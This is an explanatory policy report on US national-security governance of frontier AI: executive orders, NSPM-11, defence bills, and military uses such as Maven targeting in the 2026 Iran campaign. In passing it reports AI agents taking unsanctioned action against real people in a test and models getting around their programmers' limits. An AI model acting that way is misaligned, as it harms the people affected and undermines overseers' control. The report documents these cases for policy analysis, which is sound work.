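# Should the US government treat AI as a military security matter?

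## What does it mean to treat AI as a military security matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face or writing a program. The argument in Washington today is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are usually built by private companies. Engineers used to build one program to read satellite images and another to translate Russian. A frontier model can do both, and it can also write software and operate other programs on its own.

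There is no agreed threshold for calling an AI model a frontier model. The White House (2024) defined one as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks, in a memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. Legislatures have instead set thresholds for the computing power used in training. The EU's is 10^25 operations, and California's and New York's are ten times higher. Sexton (2026) argues in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that fixed thresholds become outdated, and the EU's is an example, since at least 30 models had passed it by June 2025. His own list from May 2026 names seven frontier models, of which five are American, one is French and one is Chinese. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic, one of the American developers, launched a newer one.

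Companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about some of their largest systems, such as the amount of training data. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said at the National Defense University in October 2024 that private leadership set AI apart from nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, which government had shaped from early on. The US Army, for example, ran the project that built the first atomic bomb. No agency runs the development of a frontier model, so the government has to buy, request or compel most of what it wants from the technology.

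Security agencies care about these models because of what they can do in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, evaluated public models and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Models' hacking abilities are also improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February that the length of cyber task models complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models from that spring were then well ahead of the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, has found thousands of software vulnerabilities by the company's count and can also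 work out how to exploit them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the main English-speaking countries, warned that AI could get past prevailing cyber defences within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test in July.

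### Three questions under one name

The question of whether AI is "a security matter" combines three separate questions: whether AI affects national security, whether security agencies should help govern how companies develop it, and whether armed forces should use it to fight. People who agree on the first, which is a question of fact, often disagree on the other two.

Little dispute remains about the facts. Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party, who had guided AI policy under different presidents, wrote in *The New York Times* in May 2026 that AI already poses immediate risks to national security. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), by a guest scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the nation cannot preserve its security on its present course. Experts do disagree about how fast AI will advance. In 2024, Sullivan said he had met some who expected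 exponential growth and others who expected a plateau, but that even the second group thought AI would be consequential.

People who agree that AI matters to national security still disagree about what should follow. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects to a small group of officials deciding, on terms outsiders cannot see, who may use it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes national security just as seriously but opposes rapid military adoption, arguing that the rush lowers the safety thresholds defence systems ought to meet. By contrast, the Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while its executive order of the same week, *Promoting Advanced Artificial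 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing new models. Anthropic supplied the US Department of Defense but fought with it over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Each of these positions is coherent. A model's ability to find flaws in power grid software is a good reason for the National Security Agency to examine the model before its release, but it is no reason to put the model in a missile.

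### AI-enabled and AI-weaponised defence

Armed forces do much more than attack, so the question about war should distinguish two uses of AI. In AI-enabled defence, they use AI to protect, detect, analyse, plan or repair, while people or conventional systems still carry out any attack. In AI-weaponised defence, AI is part of the attack, either choosing and striking targets or producing and running cyberattacks.

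These are analytical labels, not categories in US law. The White House memorandum defines eleven terms, but neither label is among them. The executive order uses the phrase "AI-enabled defensive tools" without defining it. Other writers use the words differently. Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) uses "AI-enabled warfare" in a sentence about autonomous weapons, which is nearly the opposite of the sense here. Wagman's *Weaponized AI* extends "weaponized" to cybercrime and attacks on democratic institutions. The nearest official category is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. That category is too narrow here because a person can direct every step of a cyberattack that an AI model wrote.

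Six cases show how the labels work:

| Case | What the AI does | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | Forecasts demand for fuel and parts, and plans deliveries | Enabled |
| Software patching | Finds flaws in one's own code and drafts repairs | Enabled |
| Intelligence summaries | Condenses many reports into a page for an analyst | Enabled |
| Target ranking | Puts possible targets in order for a commander | On the line |
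| Drone interceptor | Picks out an incoming drone and steers into it | Weaponised |
| Automated cyberattack | Finds a way into someone else's network and carries out the intrusion | Weaponised |

The oldest uses in this category are logistics, finding software flaws and synthesizing intelligence, all of which Sullivan named in 2024 as work that AI was already reshaping. These uses still count as enabled even when they are very close to violence. For example, an AI system may schedule a convoy that carries fuel to a bomber base, but aircrew carry out the bombing with ordinary bombs.

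Target ranking is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition puts it on the enabled side, because a person gives the order and a conventional weapon carries it out. But a commander who sees only the top ten entries on a list of four hundred has not weighed the other 390. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that AI systems already determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach the commander, so human judgment works on the machine's ordering instead of the raw situation. The essay reasons from how such systems work and does not measure how often commanders defer to them, but it suggests a sensible way to sort cases. A ranking is support if the commander has the time and independent information to overturn it, but if approval takes seconds and rests only on the ranking, the AI has in effect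 chosen the target.

People tend to be surprised that a drone interceptor counts as weaponised AI, because its purpose is purely protective and its target is a machine. It counts because the AI selects and strikes the target. The term describes this mechanism, regardless of who started the fight. Someone can want these interceptors around every airbase and still oppose a weapon that hunts people.

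There is little to argue about with the cyberattack, which has already happened. RUSI cites Anthropic's account that in late 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used a commercial AI model, combined with their own software, to run most of an operation against about thirty targets.

### Why the same tool can sit on both sides

Those hackers did not need a military model because frontier models are dual use, meaning they can be used for both civilian and military purposes, or for both defence and attack.

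Patching software and breaking into it share most of their steps. A model might read through a program and find that it never checks the length of what a user types in, then write a short test to confirm that an overlong entry causes a fault. Up to this point, a defender's work looks the same as an attacker's. The defender then writes the missing check and sends it to users, while an attacker develops the test into a working way to break in and looks for machines that haven't been patched. The executive order of June 2026 supports the defensive work by setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies pool the flaws they find and decide which to patch first.

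The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* concludes from this kind of overlap that the boundary between civilian and military AI is contractual and political, not technical, and that contracts can change overnight. This seems right, or nearly so, for code and text, but it works less well for hardware. Amending a contract can't turn an intelligence summariser into an interceptor, which needs a sensor, an airframe and a motor. Even in cyber operations, as RUSI points out, much depends on the operator's skill and on the software that lets a model use tools. Classifying a system as civilian or military therefore requires knowing what it is connected to and who directs it, as well as which model it uses.

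The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* puts the change in AI's character earlier, arguing that frontier models stop being merely commercial tools once defence bodies evaluate them, test them or build them into their work. This treats testing a model like adopting it. A ministry that buys a model for its planners has gained a capability, but a laboratory that tests the same model for dangerous abilities may have learned only that it poses a risk.

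### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations have a word for what happens when an issue moves into the hands of security officials. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional powers over it seem justified. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the parts: someone with authority makes the claim, names a danger to the survival of something valued, and asks an audience to accept measures beyond ordinary politics. The claim succeeds when the audience accepts it. Whether the danger is real is a separate matter, and the authors are careful to say so. (The converse holds too. Plenty of real dangers have gone through exactly this process.)

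They also distinguish talk of threats, which names an adversary and supports secrecy and action with few constraints, from talk of risks, which concerns the conditions that might lead to harm and supports precautions such as safety margins. A matter treated as a risk stays within normal politics, where it is traded off against other goods. In their sample of 25 American texts from government, scientific bodies and the press, they found both kinds of language, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly in the language of risk. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reached a compatible result by mapping which words occur together in official documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, "risk" had the most connections, and "safety" appeared with the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability".

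Both studies stop before June 2026, and that month looks different. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The episode combined the adversary, the urgency and the exceptional measure, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. RUSI counts the letter and the executive order as the clearest signs yet of the securitisation of frontier AI. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks the process will continue regardless, because the risks are real and states are powerful, but warns against trusting it blindly. That caution is about right for each proposed power, because a real danger may justify one measure without justifying another.

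### What the state could do

Anyone who wants security agencies to help govern AI still has to say what role the agencies should play. There are five main options, listed here from least to most control over companies.

The state can be a **customer**. NSPM-11 gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that the newest models from several vendors reach their staff quickly. A buyer of this size can also set terms, and the memorandum requires that no supplier be able to switch off or alter a mission-critical system without the government's knowledge and approval.

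As a **protector**, the state guards companies against spies and thieves. Thieves may copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let them run the model themselves. A rival may also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs. This can copy much of the model's ability without access to its weights. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this effort alongside the push for faster adoption.

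A **tester** examines models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AISI has done this since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States with companies that volunteer. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for this kind of testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The June executive order adds a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

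A **gatekeeper** decides who may use a model, or whether the public may have it at all. When the government takes this role, voluntary arrangements can become coercive. The executive order stated that it did not create a licensing system, but ten days later Lutnick's letter took two models off the market.

Finally, the state can be an **owner**, holding shares in a company or controlling it outright. The government took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Trump and other officials have also viewed stakes in AI companies favourably, RUSI reports.

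A government does not have to take on these roles in order. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the agencies responsible for the new tests still had seven weeks to design them.

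## What has the US government already decided?

Presidents Biden and Trump both told the security agencies to use more AI, and they differed mainly over the conditions. Policy towards AI developers has changed much more. The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on them. In June 2026 it then created a voluntary security review for their strongest models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, decides which models it covers. Congress has passed rules on how the Pentagon assesses and buys AI. By early December it had not passed the more detailed rules on autonomous weapons that a Senate committee approved in June.

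### From October 2024 to January 2026

Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, pressed agencies to adopt frontier models and set limits on their use. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as removing people from the steps by which a president orders a nuclear strike.

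Trump began by targeting the regulation of AI companies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, says Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, ordered an end to every measure Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models. But NSM-25 remained in effect for another sixteen months.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", mainly against China, and argued that American companies would win if the government removed regulations that got in their way. The plan also kept some government testing, asking the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

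The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, contains the line "speed wins". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, also quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend.) The claim doesn't distinguish between uses of AI. It may well be true of a translation tool, where delay slows analysts down and an error is usually recoverable, but it's much less obviously true of a weapon that picks its own targets.

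### Why the policy changed in June

Klare gives three reasons for the more cautious turn: AI models had got around the limits their programmers set, Anthropic had tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its Claude models, and Claude Mythos had turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software. The June documents support the last two reasons better than the first. NSPM-11 addresses the problem with Anthropic by restricting what suppliers can do to the systems they sell, and the executive order has models tested for hacking ability, the concern Mythos raised. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", but neither document creates a pre-release test of whether a model would act against its developer's wishes.

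Mythos is also why the order emphasises software repair so heavily. Anthropic and the administration first tried to limit who could use the model. Klare reports that AI experts soon realised other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar abilities or would have them before long. Keeping one model from attackers can therefore only delay them, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their software.

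### How the executive order works

The White House gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build the review system. Under the order, it works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.
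4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities have a lot to protect but few security specialists, and the order also directs Homeland Security to help them get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

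The length of the window was a compromise. An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A month should be enough to run a benchmark. If a model finds thousands of flaws, as Mythos Preview did, a month is a short time to fix them, because someone has to write, test and install each patch.

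Every step is voluntary. The order does not require anyone to submit a model or penalize those who decline, and it gives officials no power to delay a release, even if the test results alarm them. However, its disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the review provisions. A different clause preserves the powers that other laws give departments, so the order did not protect Anthropic from Lutnick's letter.

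Mondaq's legal analysis *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns that taking part in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that declines risks its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That seems right for the largest developers, which also want government contracts, but a small company with no federal business has less to lose.

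### What was in place after the August deadline

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, an official said the framework had been finished by the deadline, but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went through the framework with those companies, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but still declined to publish it.

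According to leaked terms reported in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Fortune's source said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. The White House reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early versions. This makes the test more realistic, since a model's abilities can change considerably late in training. It also means that officials see a dangerous model only after the company has paid for it and planned the launch.

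The "closed-source" condition is the strangest part, because it exempts open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the meeting. The executive order contains no such exemption, because its threshold depends only on what a model can do. One practical defence is that many leading open models come from China, whose developers would be very unlikely to give them to the NSA, and that the strongest closed models are more capable. But an American company could publish the weights of a model with serious hacking ability without ever entering the review.

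Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to justify, because an adversary could learn from it which attacks the NSA worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, which is supposed to set out how the government protects a company's trade secrets and who gets early access. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios argued only that the government doesn't have to publish something just because it is unclassified.

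Small developers are at the greatest disadvantage. Fortune reports that they worry customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". By September a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. The arrangement amounts to licensing only if a company that declines to take part, or does badly in the test, cannot in practice release its model, and the reported terms don't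 settle whether that is the case.

### NSPM-11

The executive order covers AI models before release. NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), was signed three days later and covers how the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies use AI once they can buy it. It replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the 2024 framework and its list of forbidden uses. NSPM-11 has no such list and does not mention nuclear weapons. It leaves the details to a new governance policy and a classified annex.

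The memorandum's policy has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. *Adaptation* means starting with commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and using customised or in-house systems where security or the mission rules those products out. *Assurance* requires systems to be tested, reliable and controllable. *Accountability* forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. The surveillance rule adds little, since it still allows any surveillance the law permits.

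The most consequential clause, under assurance, requires that no supplier be able to switch off a mission-critical system, or materially alter it without approval. The worry behind it is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a tool that its maker might switch off in the middle of an operation. But the standard is hard to meet, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, even if a contract forbids it. Taken literally, the clause suggests running copies of the model on machines the government controls. It could also slow down ordinary safety work, because retraining a model that gives dangerous advice may count as a material change that needs approval first.

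A second clause penalizes companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the four pillars. Agencies "shall direct" the termination of their contracts, as far as the law allows, which is stronger than the power to terminate that Klare describes. The clause also covers subcontractors. An agency that still needs such a company can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum defines neither "pattern" nor "repeatedly", so a supplier that refuses one use on principle can't easily tell how close it is to losing its federal business.

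Klare's word "cautious" fits the executive order better than the memorandum, NSPM-11. The memorandum requires rigorous testing, which the January strategy had treated as less important than speed. But its strictest limits apply to suppliers, and its main instruction to the military is to move faster.

The two June documents and the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed last winter, set these deadlines:

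| Due | What is due | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI | Fiscal 2026 defence act |
| 1 August 2026 | Classified cyber benchmark and voluntary framework | Executive order |
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 |
| 3 September 2026 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems, classified annex and plan for computing capacity | NSPM-11 |
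| 3 October 2026 | Faster purchasing, common testing methods, a joint risk strategy and partnerships to protect AI companies | NSPM-11 |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report to Congress | Fiscal 2026 defence act |
| 1 June 2027 | Standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Fiscal 2026 defence act |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems | Fiscal 2026 defence act |

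The White House says the August framework was finished on time. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether the memorandum's deadlines are met, because one of the products is secret and several others go to White House officials before any publication. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public information on whether the Pentagon had set up the steering committee due in April. They don't treat this as evidence of failure, since the act doesn't require an announcement.

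The order of the deadlines is itself a problem. The Pentagon had to speed up its purchases of frontier models by October 2026, eight months before it needs a standard way to assess them and fifteen months before it must finish assessing the major ones it already uses. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how the faster purchasing will fit with the buying guidelines the act requires. The NSPM-11 testing methods could fill part of this gap if they are good and agencies use them.

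### What Congress has done

Congress makes most of its military AI policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that it treats as must-pass. The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many encourage adoption, for example by promoting isolated "sandboxes" where staff can test AI tools without touching live systems. Others add oversight. For example, when the Pentagon waives its review process for an autonomous weapon, it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why.

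The act's assessment rules cover only "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, and leave out systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful of users. The rules could therefore miss a model that helps a small cell of planners choose targets, even though they would cover a chatbot that drafts routine memos for thousands of clerks.

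Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI around the start of June 2026. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most important one on 8 June. Two days later, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

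The Senate draft would put into law the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

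The draft also promotes autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposing a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Enforcement may be its weakest point, because it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

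The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. The House version is looser than the Senate's. Basumallik and colleagues write that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures that identify which humans authorise, supervise and end each use of force, while the Senate would write much more of the policy itself. But the Senate draft doesn't address the existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether a future Pentagon could use it to avoid the new rules.

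In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to regulate the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, how they protect the weights, and when a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days.

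This bill would require several things that the voluntary framework does not, including reports of problems that appear after release. It relies on the Pentagon's purchasing power, so it needs no general licensing law. But a developer without a large defence contract would have no obligations under it, however dangerous its model.

None of these 2026 proposals was law in early December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, opens with titles on procurement and research that tend to favour putting autonomous systems into service. They include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a trial of automated data security for AI systems. These titles do not resolve what happens to the Senate's rules on human judgment and nuclear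 launch, which concern the conduct of operations.

### Where official policy draws the line

Neither president's policy draws a general distinction between AI-enabled and AI-weaponised defence. NSPM-11 covers "intelligence and warfighting domains" together, and applies the same four pillars, purchasing deadline and supplier clause to a tool that summarises reports and to one that guides a missile. Its only instruction specific to weapons is to update Directive 3000.09. The executive order is almost entirely about AI-enabled defence, with its clearinghouse for software flaws and early access for hospitals and utilities, but that follows from its subject. It does not tell agencies to prefer protective uses over others.

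Congress has come closer to distinguishing military from civilian AI. The Senate draft places its heaviest duties on systems that can use force, and the fiscal 2026 act directs the Pentagon to base the level of assessment on the risk of a model's final use. Assessing models by their final use suits dual-use models better than any fixed list of military and civilian ones.

Even the Senate draft, which bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, leaves out Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. An AI system could therefore recommend what to strike, and in what order, as long as a person gave the command.

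Cyberattacks get even less attention. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons from its rules. The executive order treats AI hacking as a threat to defend against and a crime for the attorney general to prosecute. Neither the order nor the public text of NSPM-11 sets specific conditions on American agencies that use AI to break into someone else's network.

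## How does the US military use AI, and when does support become a weapon?

US forces use AI for tasks ranging from filling out travel forms to choosing what to bomb. The Maven Smart System best tests the line between support and attack. It is software that finds and ranks possible targets, but it isn't a weapon itself. People approve the targets, and conventional missiles and aircraft attack them. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day in February 2026.

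### From travel forms to drones

The military's least lethal and most widely available use of AI is GenAI.mil, a portal where staff can chat with commercial AI models. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. All three may handle sensitive data on the portal, but not classified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them until the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits.

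Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Analysts collect far more images, intercepts and reports than they can read, and AI can sort through them, pick out what has changed and pass on warnings. Warnings of threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit. With AI they take two or three seconds, according to Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations forces and whose account appears in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. This is a clear example of AI-enabled defence, even if the aircraft is on a bombing mission.

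Maven began as a Pentagon project to train software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts how Google, the first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests over AI targeting. The software company Palantir took Google's place. Its Maven Smart System brings many kinds of intelligence together on one screen, where staff can plan a strike.

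Some drones can carry out most of an attack alone. The defence company Anduril makes two, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one operator. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon therefore depends partly on how a military uses it. Just Security knew of no report that US forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offence, though the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out.

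On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command would both buy and use the machines, so that troops and engineers could change designs quickly. Hegseth took this approach from Ukraine.

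The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get it working, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

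Despite the command's name, its approved mission is largely about numbers and cost. It calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", but an unmanned drone is not necessarily autonomous, since a pilot may steer it by radio. The mission does not specify how many of the machines would choose their own targets.

### What AI does at each step of an attack

Officers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". AI can contribute at every step:

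1. Detect: Software scans drone video, satellite images and other data for possible targets. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying farm labourers home from work, according to Shabibi. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.
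2. Identify: Analysts decide what the object is and whether they may lawfully attack it. Maven helps by merging radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into a "common operating picture", as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained in a talk that Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes.
3. Rank: Maven puts possible targets in order of priority. It also finds the friendly unit best placed to strike each one and suggests which munitions to use and how to approach.
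4. Approve: A person accepts or rejects the target. Officials say that humans still approve every one, Newser reported. AI doesn't make this decision, but it has shaped most of what the approver sees.
5. Strike: In most cases a conventional weapon flies to the place that people have chosen. Some drones use AI to keep following a chosen target after they lose contact with the pilot.
6. Assess: Analysts compare images from before and after the strike to see what it hit. Software can speed up the comparison, but somebody has to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk was whether anyone checked the answer afterwards.

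AI is used mostly in the first three steps, so whether it still only supports the decision depends on how much judgment goes into the approval in the fourth.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

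Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Institute describes it as an additional layer of reasoning within Maven. US officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Identifying points of interest differs less from creating targets than it appears to, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

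The published totals don't show how often officers rejected targets that AI suggested, because some accounts give the number of targets AI generated and others give the number that forces hit. Knowing the rejection rate would help, since 1,000 strikes could come from 5,000 suggestions that officers filtered heavily or from 1,000 that they hardly filtered at all.

Cooper said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That criticism applies more to strategy than to software, because Maven can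 fill a target list very quickly but can't determine whether destroying those targets will end the war.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The evidence of American responsibility is strong. Video and missile fragments point to a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them, according to Just Security. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156, and other reports give higher totals.

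There is also good evidence that the targeting data was out of date. The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base but was walled off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had its own website. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to an investigation summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

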